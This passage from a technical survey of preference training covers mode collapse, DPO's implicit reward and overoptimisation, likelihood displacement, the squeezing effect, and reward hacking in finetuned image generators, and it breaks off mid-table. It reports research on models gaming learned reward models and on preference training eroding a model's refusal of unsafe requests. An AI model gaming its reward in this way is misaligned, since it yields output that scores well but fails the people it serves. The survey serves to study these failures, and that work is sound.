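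The researchers found a similar pattern in real models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Models trained with preferences or reinforcement learning produced a greater variety of valid programs in 32 attempts than pretrained or supervised models did. Embedding distance, which ignores quality, gave the opposite order. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more than the supervised ones, but they wrote so many more valid programs that their overall variety was still greater.

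For stories, Shypula and colleagues had a language model judge quality and similarity, then multiplied the difference between two stories by both quality scores. Preference-trained models again scored higher, but they were less varied by the same judge's similarity ratings alone. This result is weaker than the one for programs, because better writing raises the score even if the stories are no more different, and the outcome depends on how the judge weighs quality against difference.

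The combined score matters to someone who wants several usable ideas from a few attempts. The range of good answers the model can still produce matters more to someone who can generate thousands of attempts and filter them, and the pretrained model may be better for that purpose. Neither score is evidence that preference training widened that range.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one coding test and less than 10% on another. The removal of errors therefore explains most of the loss on the coding tests but little of it on the instruction-following test.

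The narrowing among correct answers makes voting less effective. Voting, a common way to improve accuracy, means sampling several solutions and taking the most frequent answer. It works less well if the samples all make the same mistake. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice the variety among its correct solutions, and voting raised its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the Think model.

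For stories, which have no correct answer, the result depends heavily on the measure. Based on embeddings, the pretrained Olmo model wrote the equivalent of 6.9 clearly different stories in 16 attempts, while the finished Think and Instruct models wrote about 2.6. But the finished models' stories were still logically distinct by the measure based on contradictions and implications, and a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line. A judge model chose the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time.

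### How alike are the models people use?

Companies seldom release the intermediate versions of their leading models, so studies can measure how repetitive those models are but can't identify which training stage made them so. *Artificial Hivemind* had more than 70 models each answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, then measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth.

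Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the answers are more alike than a shared subject would make them, but much less alike than the raw similarities suggest.

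Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When they asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river, compared with 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the earlier study. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Across all 12, the most common idea made up an average of 48% of the answers they could classify. Asking for something more original cut this to about 34%, so the models could still produce some of the missing variety when asked.

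Nobody knows how these figures compare with those for people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people asked for a metaphor for time might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the responses they received.

### What changes along with the reward

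None of these studies isolates the effect of the learned reward. Moving from supervised to preference training usually changes the prompts, the answers the model learns from and the training algorithm at the same time. A drop in variety could therefore come from the raters' preference for familiar wording, a narrow set of prompts or the algorithm.

Developers also format prompts differently, usually giving a pretrained model plain text but wrapping a request to a chat model in markers it saw throughout finetuning. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) for evidence that such templates reduce variety. *Mysteries of mode collapse* contains an early hint of this. When the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 chose random numbers more evenly than davinci did, but this worked much less well inside a chat. Written reasoning seems to matter less. Switching it off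 in the Think models left the variety of their final answers almost unchanged, so part of the narrowing lies in the weights.

Kirk and colleagues came closest to holding everything else fixed, because their supervised and PPO models summarised the same kind of Reddit post. But switching from supervised training to PPO added a reward and changed the algorithm at the same time. The RL-Zero models were trained with different rewards, using the same pretrained model and method. They kept 99% of the original variety with rewards for following instructions and 88% with rewards for working code. However, each reward was used with different prompts, and the rewards were based on rules for checking answers, not learned from human comparisons.

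## Does training directly on preferences avoid the problem?

Training directly on preferences does not avoid the problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the policy still learns a reward implicitly. As in reinforcement learning, the outputs improve for a while and then get worse. DPO also has weaknesses of its own. For example, it can make the preferred answer less likely or concentrate probability on whichever answer was already most likely.

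### From the ideal target to a training rule

The formula for the ideal target gives the optimal policy for any reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) runs this formula backwards, from the policy to the reward. The starting point is

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Dividing by p_ref(y), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives the reward:

r(y) = β ln( p*(y) / p_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and β ln Z is the same in both, so it cancels. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l,

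P(w preferred to l) = σ( β ln( p*(w) / p_ref(w) ) − β ln( p*(l) / p_ref(l) ) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). DPO puts the policy p in place of p* and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded comparisons. This is the loss that trains an ordinary reward model, with β ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)) as the score.

The three jokes show that the formula recovers the right reward. At β = 0.1, the ideal target multiplied C's odds against A by e², or about 7.4. The natural logarithm of that factor is 2, and multiplying by β gives 0.2, which is C's original reward lead over A.

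Every finetuned policy therefore has an implicit reward. If training doubles an answer's probability, that answer's implicit reward is β ln 2. The policy is exactly the ideal target for this reward. With a separate reward model, a developer can stop training the policy before it exploits all of the reward model's errors. DPO doesn't allow this, because any error in the implicit reward is already an error in the policy's probabilities.

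### The same rise and fall

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how overoptimisation would appear in this setting, and whether a slight decline in one of its experiments was an example. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, ran a much larger test. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. SLiC stops pushing two answers apart once their implicit rewards differ by 1, and IPO aims for a fixed gap between those rewards. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with summaries from the dataset.

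With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. Many of the runs with loose KL budgets did best after a quarter of the data. The models had not yet seen any comparison twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline. A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which makes single results unreliable. But the same rise and fall appeared with a Gemma model trained on conversations.

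The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model and declined almost at once, while the largest held up better. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their results with the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, R = d (a − b ln d), using win rates in place of the gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but it can't determine the exact formula.

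Length accounts for part of the problem. Earlier work had found that DPO exaggerates people's preference for longer answers. In the new experiments, length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models under these constraints rely on simple features such as length. But adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

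Neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons helped predict a DPO model's win rate. A developer therefore has to judge fresh outputs to know when to stop training. A language model judged the outputs in these experiments, and people might place the peak in win rate elsewhere.

### Answers that no comparison covers

Standard DPO never samples from the policy during training, so a reward model that overrates new outputs can't explain why the policy gets worse. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the preference comparisons cover a tiny share of possible answers and leave the policy's behaviour on the rest largely undetermined.

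Suppose a model can give answers A, B and C, and starts with equal probabilities. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. The DPO loss depends only on the odds between A and B, and is lowest when they are equal. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B therefore has the same loss as one that gives almost all of it to C and splits the rest equally. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy produces, so moving towards C would increase the penalty. DPO doesn't penalise this move because it compares the policy with the reference model only on answers in the dataset.

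The researchers also trained a small network to choose paths through a branching tree, using a single comparison between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC could each put a large share of the probability on a few paths that were not in the data. Results varied a good deal between repeated DPO runs, as expected if many policies fit the data equally well.

### Preferences that look certain

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the KL penalty stops working. If everyone prefers w to l, the Bradley–Terry formula can give that preference a probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. The ideal target then gives l a probability of zero, however large β is.

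Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples can make them look so. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses, three randomly chosen judges will all pick it about half the time. With one judge per pair, as in many datasets, every preference looks certain. The DPO loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward between the two responses grows, so only the end of training or conflicting evidence from other pairs limits the gap.

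A separate reward model is trained on the same data, but developers usually regularise it, which keeps its scores finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the resulting underfitting helps, because the KL penalty can still restrain a policy trained on finite rewards. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Their alternative, IPO (identity preference optimisation), gives the gap a finite goal. Let h be the change in the log-odds of w against l since the start of training:

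h = ln( p(w) / p_ref(w) ) − ln( p(l) / p_ref(l) )

IPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))², so it penalises a gap h that is either too large or too small. If the two answers start out equally likely and w always wins, IPO gives w a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives w a probability of 100% at both values. β therefore controls the result under IPO, as it does not under DPO, though a small β still removes most of the variety.

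To test this, the researchers trained a policy with three possible outputs, A, B and C, on three comparisons in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. The policy trained with DPO learned to always choose A at every β they tried, while the one trained with IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. This toy experiment involved no language model, but IPO's smaller KL divergences in the Pythia experiments are consistent with this result.

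### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even as both become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.5%. The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is lower, but 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the comparison.

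In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that it can occur with one prompt and one-word answers. They finetuned three models to give a preferred word when asked whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

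| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | mainly forms of "yes", also "no" with a leading space |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | forms of "no", also "yes" and "yeah" |

Llama's shift is harmless, since the new words mean the same as the preferred one, but OLMo's largely reverses the answer. Razin and colleagues explain this by how a language model selects its next word. The model represents the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers) and scores each possible word by how well that word's own vector matches it. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words share, which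 may include their negative meaning, so the remaining direction can match "Yes" better than "No".

The same effect can undo safety training. When the researchers used preference training to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop came mostly from training pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations. Removing those pairs prevented it, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability.

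However, a fall in the preferred answers' probability isn't always a bad sign. It depends on which answers become more likely instead. Developers often finetune the reference model on the preferred answers just before DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues note that almost any later change to that model will lower those answers' average log-probability. In their experiments, win rates at first rose as the preferred answers became less likely, and dropped only after the answers' probability had fallen further.

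### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, show that when training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, much of the lost probability can go to the answer that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. The cause is the softmax, the last step in a language model, which turns a score for each possible word into a probability by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

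Suppose a gradient step of size 1 makes one word less likely. The step lowers that word's score by 1 minus its probability, and raises each other word's score by its own probability. A word with a probability of 70% gains 0.70, while one at 9% gains 0.09. The table shows the result for four words.

| Word | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
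| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

D's probability was only 1%, yet pushing it down raised A by more than ten percentage points, with most of that gain coming from B and C. Pushing down A, the most likely word, instead spread probability over the others. Ren and Sutherland prove that, in this kind of model, the most likely word other than the one pushed down always gains probability. The squeeze is generally stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and the rejected word is rare.

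The example leaves out half of a DPO update, the upward push on the preferred answer. If the preferred answer were B and the rejected one D, the two pushes would cancel in the scores of A and C, and A would lose probability. But real answers have many words, and once two answers diverge, the rejected answer's later words follow text that the preferred answer doesn't contain, so the upward push no longer directly cancels the squeeze.

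To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. They tracked the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. In their main DPO experiment, almost all of these eventually became less likely. They also tracked the model's top choice for each next word, given the preceding words of the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Longer supervised finetuning beforehand, which concentrates the distribution more, made the probabilities of the other answers fall faster.

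This effect can cause mode collapse even if the reward doesn't favour the most likely answer. A model can lose variety because training made answers it would hardly ever have given even less likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the effect may also explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. But they measured probabilities, not the variety of sampled answers, so it is unknown how much the effect contributes to mode collapse.

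*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeeze to directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where the downward push makes the model's errors grow fastest. Removing that push may weaken generalisation, though. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that later in training the push began to shape the model's behaviour on unfamiliar data, and suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than supervised finetuning.

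### When does DPO match reward-model training?

Developers often describe DPO as equivalent to training a reward model and then optimising against it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this holds only if the ideal target makes every preferred answer likelier than the rejected one. Whether it does depends on the reference model:

ln( p_ref(w) / p_ref(l) ) > − ( r(w) − r(l) ) / β

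Suppose the preferred answer's reward is 0.2 higher than the rejected answer's and β is 0.1. The ideal target multiplies the preferred answer's odds relative to the rejected one by 7.4. If the reference model made the rejected answer 20 times as likely as the preferred one, the ideal target would still make it 2.7 times as likely. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO in this case optimises improvement over the reference model instead of agreement with people. A policy that cut the ratio from 20 to 5 would have a lower loss than the reference model but would still give the rejected answer more often. The gradient also weakens as the policy improves on the reference model, so training may stall before the preferred answer becomes more likely than the rejected one.

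This argument is correct about the danger of a poor reference model, but it overstates the difference between the two methods. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution used to derive DPO is valid whether or not their condition holds. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had also proved that DPO and reward-model training share an optimum whenever the best-fitting rewards are finite. With enough judgements of the pair in the example, both methods would produce the same odds of 2.7 to 1 for the rejected answer. Their optima differ when one judgement per pair makes preferences look certain. The DPO loss is then minimised by an unlimited gap between the two answers, while the true reward implies a finite one. A reward model fitted to those labels without regularisation would have the same problem.

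Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1, but DPO doesn't necessarily fail on those pairs. A long answer has a far lower total probability than a short one because every extra word lowers it, so a good answer can violate the condition merely by being long. The log-odds between paired answers had a standard deviation of 47 nats, while the reward changed them by only 0.2 nats on average.

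Their experiments with deliberately bad reference models are more convincing. They finetuned Llama on the rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40% of the data, then trained it on the remaining comparisons with either DPO or their own method, CPO (constrained preference optimisation), which requires a larger gap between the two answers. CPO's length-adjusted win rates were 8 to 12 percentage points higher than DPO's. DPO recovered less well from a bad start, but the comparison can't establish that the theoretical condition was the reason.

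### Offline and online training

Standard DPO learns offline from a fixed set of answers, often written by people or other models. In online DPO, a judge compares fresh answers from the current policy. The rejected answers are therefore more likely under the policy than in offline DPO, which weakens the squeeze. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as one reason why online DPO often outperforms the offline version.

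Ren and Sutherland tested the second explanation without online training. Before DPO, they finetuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the rejected ones were no longer rare. This model was at first slightly worse than one finetuned only on preferred answers, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. Its other answers also lost probability more slowly.

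Online training needs a judge to evaluate each new batch of responses. If that judge is a learned model, the policy can exploit its errors. Raychev and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall in online DPO too.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods in theory. With unlimited data and networks that can represent both the true reward and the ideal policy, reward-model training and DPO reach the same result. If only the reward model is too simple, DPO does at least as well, because it doesn't lose information by fitting a poor reward model. If only the policy is too simple, reward-model training does at least as well, and even online DPO may not match it. If the reward model and policy are limited in equivalent ways, offline DPO and reward-model training perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

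A separate reward model can outperform DPO when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d possible features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model designed to use only a few features can achieve an error of roughly k ln(d)/n. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the second figure is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. The advantage depends on the reward being simpler than the policy, which is plausible for some tasks but hard to check for human preferences.

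Yang and colleagues recently compared the answer quality of direct methods. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with each method and used language models to judge the answers to two sets of conversational prompts, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. One of the methods, SimPO, uses the average log-probability per token instead of a comparison with a reference model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
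|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| SLiC | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

IPO scored below DPO here, even though it resisted overoptimisation better in the Pythia experiments. Staying closer to the reference model can also mean improving less. CPO's lead over SimPO on Arena-Hard is within the reported uncertainty, and the comparison includes no model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

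Yang and colleagues also didn't measure variety. Karouzos and colleagues measured it for the DPO stage of Olmo 3, but they had no version trained with PPO on the same comparisons, so we can't tell from their results which method preserves more variety.

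## How do image generators fail under different finetuning methods?

Finetuned image generators suffer from reward hacking and mode collapse, as language models do. How this happens depends partly on what information the finetuning method uses from the reward model. A policy-gradient method uses one score for each finished picture. Reward backpropagation also uses the direction each pixel would have to change to raise that score. Diffusion-DPO, the image version of DPO, uses only which picture in each pair was preferred.

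*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng et al., 2024) suggested that backpropagation leads to more reward hacking because it has direct access to the reward's gradient. Later comparisons don't support this as a general rule. Two popular policy-gradient methods greatly reduced the variety of generated images, while some methods that use the reward's gradient preserved most of it.

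### Policy gradients over denoising steps

DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation) is the method with which Black and colleagues produced the miscounted turtles. In each round, the generator makes a batch of pictures and stores every intermediate noisy image. The reward model scores the finished pictures, and the algorithm turns each score into an advantage, which is positive if the picture beat the average for its prompt. It then goes back through the stored steps and maximises the average of

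Σ_t [ p_new(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t) ] × advantage

where x_t is the noisy image with t steps still to go. As in PPO, clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio far from 1. Because the bell curve for each step has a fixed width, the only way to make a stored step more likely is to move the curve's centre towards the point that the generator happened to draw.

The algorithm assigns the same advantage to every step in generating a picture, regardless of which steps made it good, so it needs many pictures to average out the randomness. But it works with any reward, including one without a gradient, such as file size. DPOK, developed by another group at about the same time, adds a KL penalty and mostly trains a separate model for each prompt, whereas Black and colleagues trained on up to 398 prompts at once.

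Training on many prompts lets improvements spread from one prompt to another. The original generator never succeeded at drawing "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had almost nothing to reinforce, but training on the other prompts helped it improve on this one. Training on 45 animals also changed how the generator drew everyday objects, so a drift in style can reach prompts that the developers never trained on.

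Many newer generators are flow models, which usually add no noise after the start. The same starting noise then always gives the same picture, so a policy gradient has no random steps to reinforce. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, solve this by adding noise at each step and adjusting the step's direction to keep the distribution of pictures the same. They then apply GRPO, which samples a group of pictures for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each picture's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

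Because of this division, GRPO still updates the model as strongly as before when all the pictures for a prompt have become nearly equal in quality. Four pictures with rewards of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly the same as four pictures with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. When the pictures are this close, the remaining gaps in reward are more likely to be errors of the reward model.

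### Passing the reward's gradient back

ReFL (reward feedback learning) runs the denoising process up to some intermediate step without tracking gradients. From that noisy image, it makes the network predict the finished picture in a single jump:

predicted picture = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) × predicted noise) / √ᾱ_t

Here ᾱ_t is the share of the noisy image's variance that comes from the picture. The reward model scores the prediction, and the training algorithm passes the score's gradient back through this one jump into the network's weights. DRaFT runs the denoising process to the end and passes the gradient back through the last K steps. DRaFT-1 uses only the final step, and DRaFT-40 uses all the steps of a 40-step generator. AlignProp also passes the gradient back through denoising steps, but chooses how many at random.

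Backpropagating through the reward model gives a gradient of 786,432 numbers for a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, whereas a policy gradient method learns from a single score. This detail lets backpropagation learn from few samples, but also makes it good at finding flaws in the reward model. Image networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, in which small changes to a picture cause disproportionately large changes in the network's output. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues show pictures from the backpropagation methods ReFL and DRaFT with excessive detail and fine-grained noise, which raise the reward but look wrong to people.

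Neither method includes a KL penalty. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adjoint Matching* that both rely on rules of thumb, such as truncating the gradient, to keep the generator close to the original. Developers also have to stop training early, because a generator that maximised the reward alone would produce only a single picture.

### Training on pairs of pictures

DPO's loss needs the log-ratio of an output's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Nobody can compute this for a picture, because many different denoising paths could end in the same picture, and its probability adds up all of them. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets around this in three steps:

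1. It compares whole denoising paths instead of finished pictures. The log-ratio for a path is a sum with one computable term per step.
2. A picture in a preference dataset comes without a path, so the method makes one by adding noise to the picture, as ordinary diffusion training does. This path stands in for those that the generator itself would have taken.
3. The function −ln σ in DPO's loss is convex, so the loss at an average is never greater than the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality). The method can therefore train on one randomly chosen step at a time, and what it minimises is an upper bound on the loss for the whole path.

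The steps of both models are bell curves of the same width, so the log-ratio for a step reduces to how well the two networks predict the noise. Let e_w be the policy's squared error in predicting the noise in the preferred picture and e_l its error for the rejected one, with e_w,ref and e_l,ref for the reference model. The loss for one step is

−ln σ( −(k/2) [ (e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref) ] )

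where k is proportional to β. The original recommendation corresponds to a k of 4,000 to 10,000, which is so large because the differences in error are tiny.

This loss allows an image version of likelihood displacement, where the loss can fall while the policy gets worse at reconstructing both the preferred and the rejected picture. For example, if all the errors start at 0.100 and the policy's errors rise to 0.101 for the preferred picture and 0.103 for the rejected one, then with k at 5,000 the value inside σ is 5, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.007. The loss doesn't determine what the policy draws instead.

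Like DPO for text, standard Diffusion-DPO learns from outputs that people have already compared. If a reward model labels the generator's own pictures instead, the labels can contain the reward model's errors. Either way, the method learns how to improve a picture only from the pairs, so it depends heavily on how good those pictures are.

### What image reward models overrate

Much of the drift in style comes from the reward model. Black and colleagues used the LAION aesthetics predictor, trained on 176,000 human ratings of pictures, as one of their rewards. The top-rated pictures were mostly artworks, and finetuning changed the generator's animals from natural-looking images to artistic drawings. A user who asked for a photograph would count this as a failure, though the raters may really have preferred the artworks.

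The vision-language reward produced a similar drift. As the pictures began to match prompts such as "a bear washing dishes" more closely, nearly all of them became more like cartoons or artworks. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing household chores may appear mostly in illustrations in the original training data, or that the model that described the pictures may recognise simple cartoons more easily. The experiment didn't show whether the drift came from the generator or the reward.

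HPS-v2.1, a widely used reward model based on CLIP, gives high scores to smooth, glossy pictures. Chen and colleagues found that the model scored a glossy picture lower when they added the word "realistic" to the prompt. It had therefore originally rewarded a finish that the prompt didn't specify.

Some biases show only across many pictures. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues finetuned Stable Diffusion 2 with ImageReward, a reward model trained on 137,000 expert comparisons, and used a classifier to sort the people in the generated pictures into four skin-tone groups. They measured how far the four shares were from equal, on a scale from 0 for an even split to 0.87 for everyone in one group. This distance rose from 0.567 before finetuning to 0.659 after. ImageReward scores one picture at a time, so it can't penalise a generator for always producing people with similar skin tones.

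Rule-based rewards have different side effects. When Black and colleagues rewarded small file sizes, the generator removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left. When they rewarded large files, it added fine noise and sharp edges. These rewards contain no learned error, because the rule measures file size exactly. The pictures got worse because file size was never meant to represent everything people want from a picture.

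### Does access to the gradient cause more hacking?

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues based their hypothesis on a comparison of five methods. They finetuned Stable Diffusion 2 with each, using ImageReward and the same 1.5 million user prompts, until training converged. They had people compare pictures for 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison. The table gives the average scores on one set of test prompts and the overall human ranking. The reward-weighted method trains on the original generator's pictures, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. RAFT repeatedly trains on the current generator's highest-scoring pictures.

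| Method | ImageReward (used in training) | Aesthetic score | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 0.170 | 5.783 | not ranked |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL reached by far the highest learned reward, but people ranked it fourth, a clear sign of reward hacking. However, it also optimised the reward much further than the other methods, so the result may reflect the amount of optimisation rather than the method. DRaFT is a fairer comparison with the policy gradient because the two reached nearly the same reward. People ranked DRaFT lower, and its aesthetic score fell below the original generator's.

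The DRaFT result is evidence for the hypothesis, but the policy-gradient method in that comparison also kept training on ordinary pictures from a large dataset to limit overoptimisation, which standard DRaFT doesn't do. Reward hacking can also occur with policy gradients, as in the turtle example.

### Same reward gradient, different results

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compare gradient-based methods more broadly. Their own method, Adjoint Matching, combines the reward's gradient with a KL penalty. This is harder to do correctly for images than for text, because the usual penalty compares denoising paths that start from the same noise, and finetuning can't change how often each kind of starting noise occurs.

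Suppose half of all starting noise leads to picture A or B with equal chances, and the other half likewise leads to C or D. The reward gives A seven times as much weight as each of the others, so the ideal target is 70% A and 10% for each of the rest. With the usual penalty, A and B must still share half the probability, so the optimum is about 44% A, 6% B and 25% each for C and D. If the generator adds no noise after the start, each starting noise leads to only one picture, and the penalised optimum is the original generator.

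Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the generator adds enough noise early in the process to make the finished picture independent of the starting noise. They use this "memoryless" schedule during finetuning, after which the generator can run without the extra noise. They train the network by passing the reward's gradient backwards through the original generator's steps and fitting the change at each step to the result. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that this signal generally differs from the true gradient along the path, but takes less computation and leaves the optimum unchanged.

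Each finetuning method started from the same flow model and ran for roughly the same amount of time, with ImageReward as the reward. HPS v2, a reward model not used in training, scored the results. Variety is the average distance between pictures for the same prompt, measured with a network that estimates visual similarity. All the pictures in the table were sampled without extra noise.

| Method | HPS v2 | Variety |
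|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| ReFL | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DPO | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.0004 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint Matching was run at several optimisation strengths, so we can compare its variety with that of other methods at about the same HPS v2 score. Its most strongly optimised version matched DRaFT-1's score with 36% more variety, and its least optimised version slightly outscored ReFL with 32% more. Adjoint Matching's lead in variety over DRaFT-40 was only 9%, which is within the uncertainty of three training runs. All these methods use the reward's gradient, so using it doesn't by itself determine how much variety a generator loses for a given gain in score.

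DRaFT-1 lost more variety than DRaFT-40, even though it passes the gradient through only one sampling step. This may be because each DRaFT-1 update takes less compute, so more updates fit into the same training time.

Even Adjoint Matching lost about a quarter to a third of the original variety, but a generator close to the ideal target would have lost almost all of it. At β = 0.00008, a reward 0.1 higher multiplies a picture's odds under that target by e¹²⁵⁰. Training must therefore have ended far from the target.

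DPO preserved nearly all the variety because it barely changed the generator, and the HPS v2 score fell slightly. The researchers had adapted Diffusion-DPO to use pictures from the current generator, with ImageReward supplying the preferences. The original method uses selected pictures that are often better than the generator's own. The result shows that a generator learns little from pairs of mediocre pictures, but it is not a fair test of Diffusion-DPO with good human data. The comparison also includes no policy-gradient method, so it can't test the 2024 hypothesis directly.

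### DivGenBench

Chen and colleagues compared policy gradients with a gradient-based method, using FLUX.1 Dev, a widely used open flow model. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 each for identity, style, layout and tone. Each prompt specifies the feature to generate, so the scores don't measure how much a generator's pictures vary when the prompt is vague.

A lower identity score means the faces differ more, while a higher score on any of the other three parts means more variety. The table also gives the HPS-v2.1 reward and the score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the objects named in the prompt. SRPO passes the reward's gradient back through a one-step prediction of the finished picture.

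| Method | HPS-v2.1 | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before finetuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| *Trained on HPS-v2.1* | | | | | | |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
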